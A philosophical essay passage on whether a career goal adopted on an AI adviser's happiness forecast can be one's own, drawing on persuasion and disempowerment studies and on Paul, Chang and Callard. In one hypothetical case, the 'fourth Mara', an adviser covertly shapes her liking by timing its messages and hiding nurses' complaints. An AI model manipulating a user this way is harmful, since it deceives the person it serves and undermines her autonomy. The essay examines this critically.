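There is stronger evidence that AI systems can persuade people without predicting anything about them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Canvassers don't need to know how donors will feel in five years to persuade them to give. An adviser with the same skill might persuade people to enrol in a nursing course whether or not its forecasts were accurate.

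Changing careers takes a longer commitment than making a donation, though. Mara would have to keep agreeing with the adviser through the application, the fees and the first winter on the wards, and the effect of a good pitch might wear off before then.

People also seem to pay some attention to the reasons they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Ethan Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Participants seldom adopted the badly justified advice. This should protect Mara from an adviser that justifies its advice badly, but it would protect her less from one that can argue well for any career.

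An experiment could separate trust from persuasion by having advisers make the same case for a career while varying what people are told about each adviser's past accuracy. If people were as likely to follow an adviser with a poor record as one with a good one, they would be responding to the pitch. This comparison wasn't possible in the studies of future selves, because none of the avatars had a record to report.

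### Handing over the judgment

Some people go beyond asking for advice and let the chatbot decide what is right or what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They asked whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over actions that ought to express the user's own values.

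One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. For value judgments, the levels were roughly as follows:

- None: the AI helps users to work out what they value.
- Mild: users occasionally ask for its opinion but keep the final say.
- Moderate: users regularly ask it to settle what is right, for example by asking whether they are good people.
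- Severe: users systematically leave moral judgment to it, and may say they trust only its guidance.

The researchers found that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). The other two were less common but occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, a news report, puts severe cases of handing over actions at 1 in 6,000.

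About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Users kept asking Claude questions such as "am I wrong?" and mostly accepted the answers, so it rarely had to press its verdicts on them. The actions they handed over most often concerned personal relationships, followed by work and careers.

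Sharma and colleagues call these cases potential harm because relying on someone else's judgment isn't always bad. Patients, for example, may be right to rely on their doctors. To find actual harm, the researchers looked for signs in the conversations that users had acted on a false belief or against their own values. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in about 270 conversations, or 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them and expressed no regret.

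The researchers found no one in this sample who had clearly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own, but they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. They acknowledge this limitation and compare such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise only years later. Mara's case would be even harder to detect, because she might well thank an adviser that had changed her values.

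Users' ratings don't solve this problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it. So people tended to approve of handing over a decision unless they had noticed it going wrong.

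Anthropic was studying its own product, so it has an obvious interest in finding that harm is rare, and its models did most of the classifying. In announcing the study, Anthropic says that AI's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases, but the researchers measured only risks. In their favour, they included people from outside the company and published their instructions to the classifier so that others could test rival chatbots. They also reported an unwelcome rise, between late 2024 and late 2025, in risky conversations among those that users had rated. They couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed.

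### From asking to acting

People seem more willing to consult an AI adviser than to let it act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the US and the UK to choose among three AI advisers. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values, which the researchers used to infer what each person would favour in eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency.

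The advisers differed in whether they recommended the option the participant's values favoured and whether they appealed to those values. People were asked whom they would consult about a similar decision.

| What the adviser recommended | Whose values it appealed to | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The other option | The participant's | 40% |
| The option the participant's values favoured | The participant's | 31% |
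| The option the participant's values favoured | Competing values | 29% |

People apparently don't just want an adviser to agree with them. Mara, an accountant, might welcome a recommendation to become a nurse if the adviser connected it to something she already cares about in her work, such as getting things exactly right for people who depend on her. But the researchers only inferred which option each person would favour, so some participants may have chosen the adviser that recommended "the other option" because they preferred that option.

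Participants then imagined using the advisers for new tasks, such as answering someone close to them after a conflict, dividing up a charity donation or screening job applicants. This time they could also refuse all three advisers. They did so in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult the adviser, in 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to check, and in 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf.

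Comparing consulting with acting is the most informative because both used the same six tasks. The drafting tasks involved different situations, so some of the difference between drafting and the other two may come from the tasks themselves. People with stronger priorities among their values were also more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. For drafting, the third of participants with the strongest priorities refused in 41 per cent of cases, and the third with the weakest refused in 16 per cent.

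The tasks were imaginary, had no consequences and included no life decisions. Even so, people would have let an AI system act for them in 62 per cent of cases, which seems high for tasks like apologising.

The implications of letting an adviser act are less obvious for a transformative choice. Mara's adviser could fill in her application and write her resignation letter, but she would still have to work the night shifts. Perhaps the greater danger is that the adviser would make each step so easy that she drifted, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, into the new career.

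### The missing years

None of these studies tested an adviser like Mara's. Testing one would require a system with a proven record to forecast how a transformative choice would change someone's values. Researchers would then have to follow that person for years to see whether the forecast was right and whether acting on it had been a good idea.

The study with the longest follow-up among them is about companionship rather than advice. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, and a second survey about a year later. It links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, and attributes this to less contact with other people. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use a companion, though, so it is hard to be sure what caused what.

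Only 439 people, or 37 per cent, answered the second survey. If a study of career changes kept only that share of its participants each year, fewer than 1 in 100 would remain after five years. Losses would probably slow, and researchers could pay people to stay in touch. But those who had given up nursing might be the least likely to reply, which would make the forecasts look better than they were.

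## Can a goal adopted on another's forecast be your own?

The people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted knew almost at once that the words weren't theirs. Mara may never have that kind of realization. After five happy years working in a hospice, she would probably say that becoming a nurse was her own goal, while her old business partner might still say that a machine put the idea into her head. They could both be right, because he would mean where the goal came from and she would mean how she feels about it now, but neither would have explained why she adopted it.

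### A suggestion and a reason

Where a goal came from settles very little about whether it is your own. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) retells Jean Hampton's example of an American investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, worked in computing, took a business degree and made a lot of money on Wall Street. Then he realised that he might die without having gone to clown school, so he quit and went. Hampton thinks the banker became the author of his own life by doing what he wanted instead of what other people wanted him to want.

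Clowning would have been just as much his own goal if a teacher had suggested it after watching him make the class laugh. He could also have thought of banking without any help and gone into it only to please his parents. His reasons for taking up each goal seem to matter more than who thought of it.

We can find out what Mara's reason is by imagining that the adviser takes back its forecast. Suppose it tells her, a week after she enrols, that it mixed up her file with another accountant's. If she enrolled only because of the 8, she no longer has a reason to go. But perhaps the suggestion reminded her of the nurse who sat with her father, and she realised she wanted to be able to do that for people. She would still have that reason, and the adviser would only have brought up the subject. Many people would have a mix of both reasons. They would want to do the work but would also have relied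 on the forecast to rule out misery, so they might sensibly pause without giving up the goal.

Some philosophers look instead at whether a person approves of what she wants. Harry Frankfurt contrasted an unwilling drug addict, who rejects his craving, with a willing one, who approves of it. If approval were enough, nursing would be Mara's own goal as soon as she was glad to have it. But whatever produced the desire may also have produced the approval, as with the contented lobotomy patients. Callard adds that approving of oneself can't create a new value, because people approve or disapprove by the values they already have. While still an accountant, Mara might conclude that someone as conscientious as she is ought to care about the dying, but she wouldn't yet care any more than before.

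### Knowing what kind of choice it is

Under Paul and Bloom's definition, a choice is authentic only if the chooser imagines herself into her options, which nobody could do in a transformative choice. In her 2019 reply to her critics, Paul asks only that the chooser understand that she is deciding what kind of person to be, and that she may change in ways she can't foresee. Paul writes that this decision "isn't something that experts, or even other people, should decide for you".

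On Paul's account, a woman who hears that she would be happier as a mother can authentically choose to have a child if she wants to discover what that life is like and is willing to rebuild her own around it. She can also authentically refuse, and Paul rejects the paternalistic idea that she would then be failing to recognise what is best for her. But her choice would not be authentic if she had a child simply because experts said it would make her happier.

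So Mara could hear the forecast of 7.2 against 6 and authentically say yes or no. Paul doesn't explain how much the number may influence an authentic yes. It seems harmless for Mara to want the discovery and also check that she probably won't be miserable. But if she would go anywhere the adviser forecast an 8, the adviser has in effect decided what kind of person she will be.

Ismael objects that Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir meant something different by authenticity. They wanted people's actions to come from themselves, not from misguided ideas of duty, other people's demands, or forces such as addiction and infatuation. Their view doesn't require anyone to know beforehand who she will become, or to act from a fixed character, which Sartre denied that people have. Ismael therefore thinks openness to unexpected change is part of living authentically. Someone who enters a marriage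 or a new job in good faith expects it to change her and is willing to let it.

Paul admits that her notion differs from Sartre's. She asks mainly how people can make reasonable sense of their lives when they can't know who they will become, and less whether an action comes from someone's true self or from an outside authority. But she adds that the worry about outside authority returns when people rely on experts.

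That is a large exception in Mara's case, because she is relying on an adviser. Suppose her adviser carefully explains that nursing would change what kind of person she is, and then spends a month talking her into wanting the change. She would understand her choice as well as Paul requires, but we might still doubt that she was living on her own terms, which is how Ismael describes Sartre's ideal.

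### Putting yourself behind an option

Chang thinks Paul makes experience too important. Mike May, an American who partly regained his sight after 43 years of blindness, had to consider how sight would affect his relationships and what he could do without help, as well as how he wanted his life to feel. Chang says that people facing such decisions are choosing between ways their lives might go, and she has her own account of how they can make one of those ways their own.

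Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. If a child wants a toy that would make her feel safe and happy, her parent has a "given" reason to buy it. That reason doesn't depend on anything the parent has decided. A parent who has committed to the child's needs also has a "will-based" reason, which the commitment created. Given reasons come first, so if the toy would be bad for the child, no commitment can make buying it the right choice. Without this rule, people could justify anything by choosing it. Chang mentions a well-known objection to a similar theory, that a Mafioso could give himself a good reason to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps merely by deciding to.

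People can create will-based reasons only when their given reasons run out, which usually happens when two options are "on a par". Options on a par can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose Mara finds accountancy more pleasant and nursing more worthwhile, and can't say that either is better overall. Her firm then offers her a slightly larger pension. This would make accountancy better if the two careers had been exactly equal, so if accountancy still isn't better, they were on a par.

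Mara can then commit to some feature of nursing, such as keeping dying people company. The commitment gives her a new reason, so she now has more reason to be a nurse than an accountant. She has changed who she is by choosing, before the work itself could change her. If she doesn't commit, she may still end up working in the hospice by drifting into it, or by "plumping", which means picking an option for no reason.

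An adviser that gives each career a single rating can't tell Mara that the two are on a par, meaning that neither is better and a slight improvement to one wouldn't make it better. If both careers were rated 6, adding a tenth of a point to one would make it the better choice. Ratings of 7.2 and 6 therefore make it seem that Mara has nothing left to decide. To tell her that the careers are on a par, the adviser would have to say that they are good in different ways and that it doesn't know how to add them up.

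If only the adviser can see what is good about nursing, Mara faces two difficulties. First, she has to commit to something about the job, and all she knows about it is its rating of 8. She could commit to having a life she rates highly, but this would commit her just as much to dentistry if dentistry had the higher rating. Second, she could be wrong about whether her reasons have run out, because Chang is mostly concerned with the reasons people actually have, whatever they believe. If nursing is much better in a way that only the adviser can see, Mara's given reasons already favour it and leave nothing for a commitment to settle, so she can't make it her own that way.

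Even when Mara knows her options well, it isn't obvious how committing to something could create a reason to do it. Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that the power to create reasons this way seems mysterious. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that theories of this kind are controversial and that Chang's account of transformative choice inherits their problems.

It may also be hard to tell whether someone has committed. Chang allows that people can commit without noticing, like a man who thinks of himself as a carefree bachelor but would give his life for the partner he has lived with for decades. If Mara can be committed without knowing it, she can presumably also believe she is committed when she isn't. What she later gives up for her patients would be better evidence than how determined she felt when she enrolled.

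### Learning to value something

Callard starts from a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about. If they don't, they came to her by accident or from outside, so she didn't bring about the change herself. For example, if Mara wants a satisfying life and retrains because the adviser says nursing will provide one, she has found a new means to an old end. When she enrols, her goal of satisfaction is her own, but she doesn't yet value nursing.

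This is also a problem for Chang. Callard considers Sartre's young man, who must choose between fighting for his country and caring for his mother. He can settle the matter by devoting himself to one of them, but only because he already cares about both. His decision doesn't explain how he came to care. Similarly, committing might help Mara if she were torn between two careers she already valued, but not if nursing meant nothing to her.

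In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard says that people learn values, rather than deciding to have them or passively letting others shape them. She calls this kind of learning aspiration. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class before she loves classical music. The student partly wants a good grade, and is embarrassed that she needs one to make her listen. She is trying to become someone who listens for the sake of the music. The student's reason for taking the class has a "proximate face", which appeals to what she wants now, and a "distal face", which points to what she would want if she succeeded.

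Callard calls reasons of this kind "proleptic". In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, Thomason quotes Callard's description of them as provisional, reflecting an "inchoate, anticipatory and indirect grasp" of something good. The student can act rationally on such a reason as long as she knows her idea of what she is after isn't quite right. She judges her progress against the listener she hopes to become, even though that person doesn't exist yet.

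Mara, who hopes to become a nurse, tries to understand the nurse she might become. An adviser could easily interfere with this by claiming to speak for her later self. If Mara only consults a forecast, she learns how pleased she will be as a nurse, but not what she will care about.

Aspirants do need other people, but Callard says that teachers and parents "assist, rather than substitute for" what the person does herself. She compares the self to a boat that its sailors have to rebuild at sea. They could eventually turn a rowing boat into a warship, as long as the people replacing the planks are on board. So the adviser could send Mara things to read, find her a course and arrange visits, but Mara would have to do the learning.

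Mara would also need people who already love nursing, because Callard says aspirants rely on others to care about what they themselves are still struggling to care about. The adviser can forecast well without caring about nursing, so a retired nurse might make a better mentor. Callard, quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, says that at some point it becomes fitting for someone to tell an aspirant to try harder or to give up. That person has to know both the field and the aspirant. An adviser with records of thousands of trainees might know the field fairly well, but it would also have to follow what Mara was learning, not just how satisfied she was.

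If the adviser could see the value of nursing but Mara couldn't, she would have only the proximate half of a reason. She might think, "It says I'd be glad," but she wouldn't know what she was trying to get better at. Callard similarly doubts that a young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" is aspiring, unless she is looking for something more specific. Mara's memory of her father's nurse might be enough, since it would give her a small part of the value to start from.

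Callard's account may be too austere. Wolfson (2024) objects in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. People often take up a pursuit simply because they like it. If Mara spent an afternoon in the hospice and enjoyed talking to an old man about his garden, she would have an ordinary reason to go back and no need to be embarrassed about it.

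Callard's claim to Marshall that nobody can become bad by aspiring is harder to accept. Her reason is that aspiring is learning, and people can't learn what isn't true. So if nursing were a worthless career, Mara couldn't make it her own by aspiring, however hard she worked. But a man who spends years training himself to love cruelty seems to have made cruelty his own, which is part of what is wrong with him. Callard can blame him for failing to aspire to something better, but whether a goal is someone's own still seems separate from whether it is worth having.

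She is more persuasive when she says that people can be more or less responsible for their values. If two children come to love the same piece of music, the one with talent, a musical family and plenty of free time is likely to be less responsible for that love than the one who had to struggle. If the adviser removed every difficulty from Mara's path, becoming a nurse might likewise be less her own achievement, but that doesn't seem a good reason to make her training harder.

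### Four versions of Mara

Imagine four versions of Mara who all become nurses and rate their lives at 8 five years later.

1. The first sees that 7.2 is more than 6 and enrols. She would have become a dentist if dentistry had come out at 7.3.
2. The second believes the forecast but goes because she wants to find out who she would be as a nurse.
3. The third thinks the suggestion odd but volunteers at the hospice for a few months. She gradually notices things she had missed, such as how a good nurse can tell that a silent patient wants company, and decides to retrain so that she can do the same.
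4. The fourth was also curious and enrolled. In year five she learns that the adviser had been shaping what she liked all along. It sent her messages after good shifts and none after bad ones, and it kept nurses' complaints out of her reading.

None of the three philosophers discusses these exact cases, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their accounts.

| Is nursing her own goal? | Paul | Chang | Callard |
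|---|---|---|---|
| She obeys the forecast | No | No, though it may be the rational choice | Not yet |
| She wants to find out | Yes | Only if she commits to something about nursing | Not yet, unless she is after something specific |
| She tries the work and sees its point | Yes, if she knows that going on will change her | Yes, if she commits to it | Yes |
| She learns that the adviser shaped her liking | Her decision may be, but the adviser partly decided who she became | Her liking isn't, but she may still be able to commit | Only as far as she did the learning herself |

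Much of the disagreement arises because Paul, Chang and Callard are judging different things. Paul looks at the decision and what the person understood when she made it. Chang looks for a commitment, which Mara could make when she enrols or years later. Callard looks at how someone came to care. The second Mara could therefore make her own decision to retrain even if nursing is not yet a value of her own. Similarly, someone who books a trip to Europe to find herself has decided to go, even if she has no idea what she is looking for.

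Paul and Callard disagree about whether curiosity is enough. For Paul, the second Mara's wish to discover who she will become is the right sort of reason, while Callard would probably say that she is waiting to acquire a value. Paul seems right about the decision to retrain. But if the second Mara is still only curious in her third year, it would be strange to say she had made nursing her own.

The third Mara has the strongest claim to a goal of her own, but Chang and Callard could still disagree about her. She might understand why nursing matters yet still wonder whether to go back to her old firm. Callard could say that she had come to value nursing through her own efforts, while Chang would ask whether she had ever committed herself to it.

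The verdict on the first Mara could change. She may begin by obeying the forecast and then learn on the wards what the third Mara learned. By year five, the two could be hard to tell apart.

The fourth Mara is the hardest case, since parents and teachers also shape what people like. Paul's account helps least with her case, because a choice can be authentic even if the person couldn't foresee how it would change her. Chang treats this kind of influence as something that happened to Mara, so it gives her no commitment of her own. If she now finds that staying and leaving are on a par, she can commit to staying. For Callard, it matters whether the adviser helped her notice good things that were really there or only made her feel good. Mara could begin to find out by stopping the messages for a few months, reading the complaints and seeing what she still liked about the work.

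### What would make it hers?

Telling someone how others are influencing her isn't enough to make a goal her own, though people often suggest it is. The first Mara could know everything about how the adviser works and still do whatever it recommends. Such disclosure isn't always necessary either. If a woman learns at thirty that her parents left good novels around the house so that she would come to love reading, she will probably laugh. The fourth Mara has more reason to be upset, because the adviser hid what she might dislike about nursing, while the novels only showed the girl more of what she could enjoy about reading. Disclosure matters most when an influence worked by hiding something from the person. If Mara still cares about nursing after seeing what the adviser hid, that is good evidence that nursing is now her own goal, though it doesn't excuse the adviser.

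Having real alternatives seems important to whether Mara made a choice at all. If the adviser had quietly made accountancy look hopeless, she could hardly have chosen nursing over it. Chang's account also requires two options for the person to be torn between. But people sometimes feel most themselves when they can't seriously consider anything else, as Ullmann-Margalit's converts do. So even without a real alternative, Mara might still care about the work in her own right.

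A goal can be your own even if you can't reverse the decision to pursue it. Otherwise, nobody could own the decision to have a child or take a permanent religious vow. Some people even give up the option to turn back in order to commit themselves. The adviser still has reason to keep that option open, because it lets a person correct a mistake and can help show whether they want to stay. If Mara could return to accountancy at the end of her second year and doesn't, her staying is some evidence that she wants to be there and isn't just stuck.

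A growing grasp of the value comes closest to what the first Mara lacks. She starts by taking the adviser's word for it and could end up seeing reasons for herself, which she would still have if the adviser withdrew its forecast. This takes time, so nobody can be sure on the day she enrols that it will happen. She should also be able to say what the work has taught her to notice and what is bad about it, because growing fonder of the job is not enough.

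Suppose the adviser had recommended having a child instead. Mara could not undo that choice, so she couldn't rely on having a way back. She could still have real alternatives, but only until she decided. Disclosure would also have to come earlier, because a mother who finds out that her adviser hid other parents' regrets can't resign, as a nurse could if she found out in year five that it had hidden the complaints.

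A growing grasp of the value survives best, because some of the learning can happen before the choice and the rest after it. Thomason quotes Callard's view that a moment of "let's go for it" belongs to "a longer transformative journey", and many people spend years thinking about children and being around other people's before having their own. Mara could do the same before acting on the forecast. Once she had a child, she could keep learning what was good about being a parent, but she might find it harder to distinguish that learning from making the best of a life she couldn't leave. If she wanted to check that the goal was hers and not just the adviser's, she would have to do most of the checking before she had the child.
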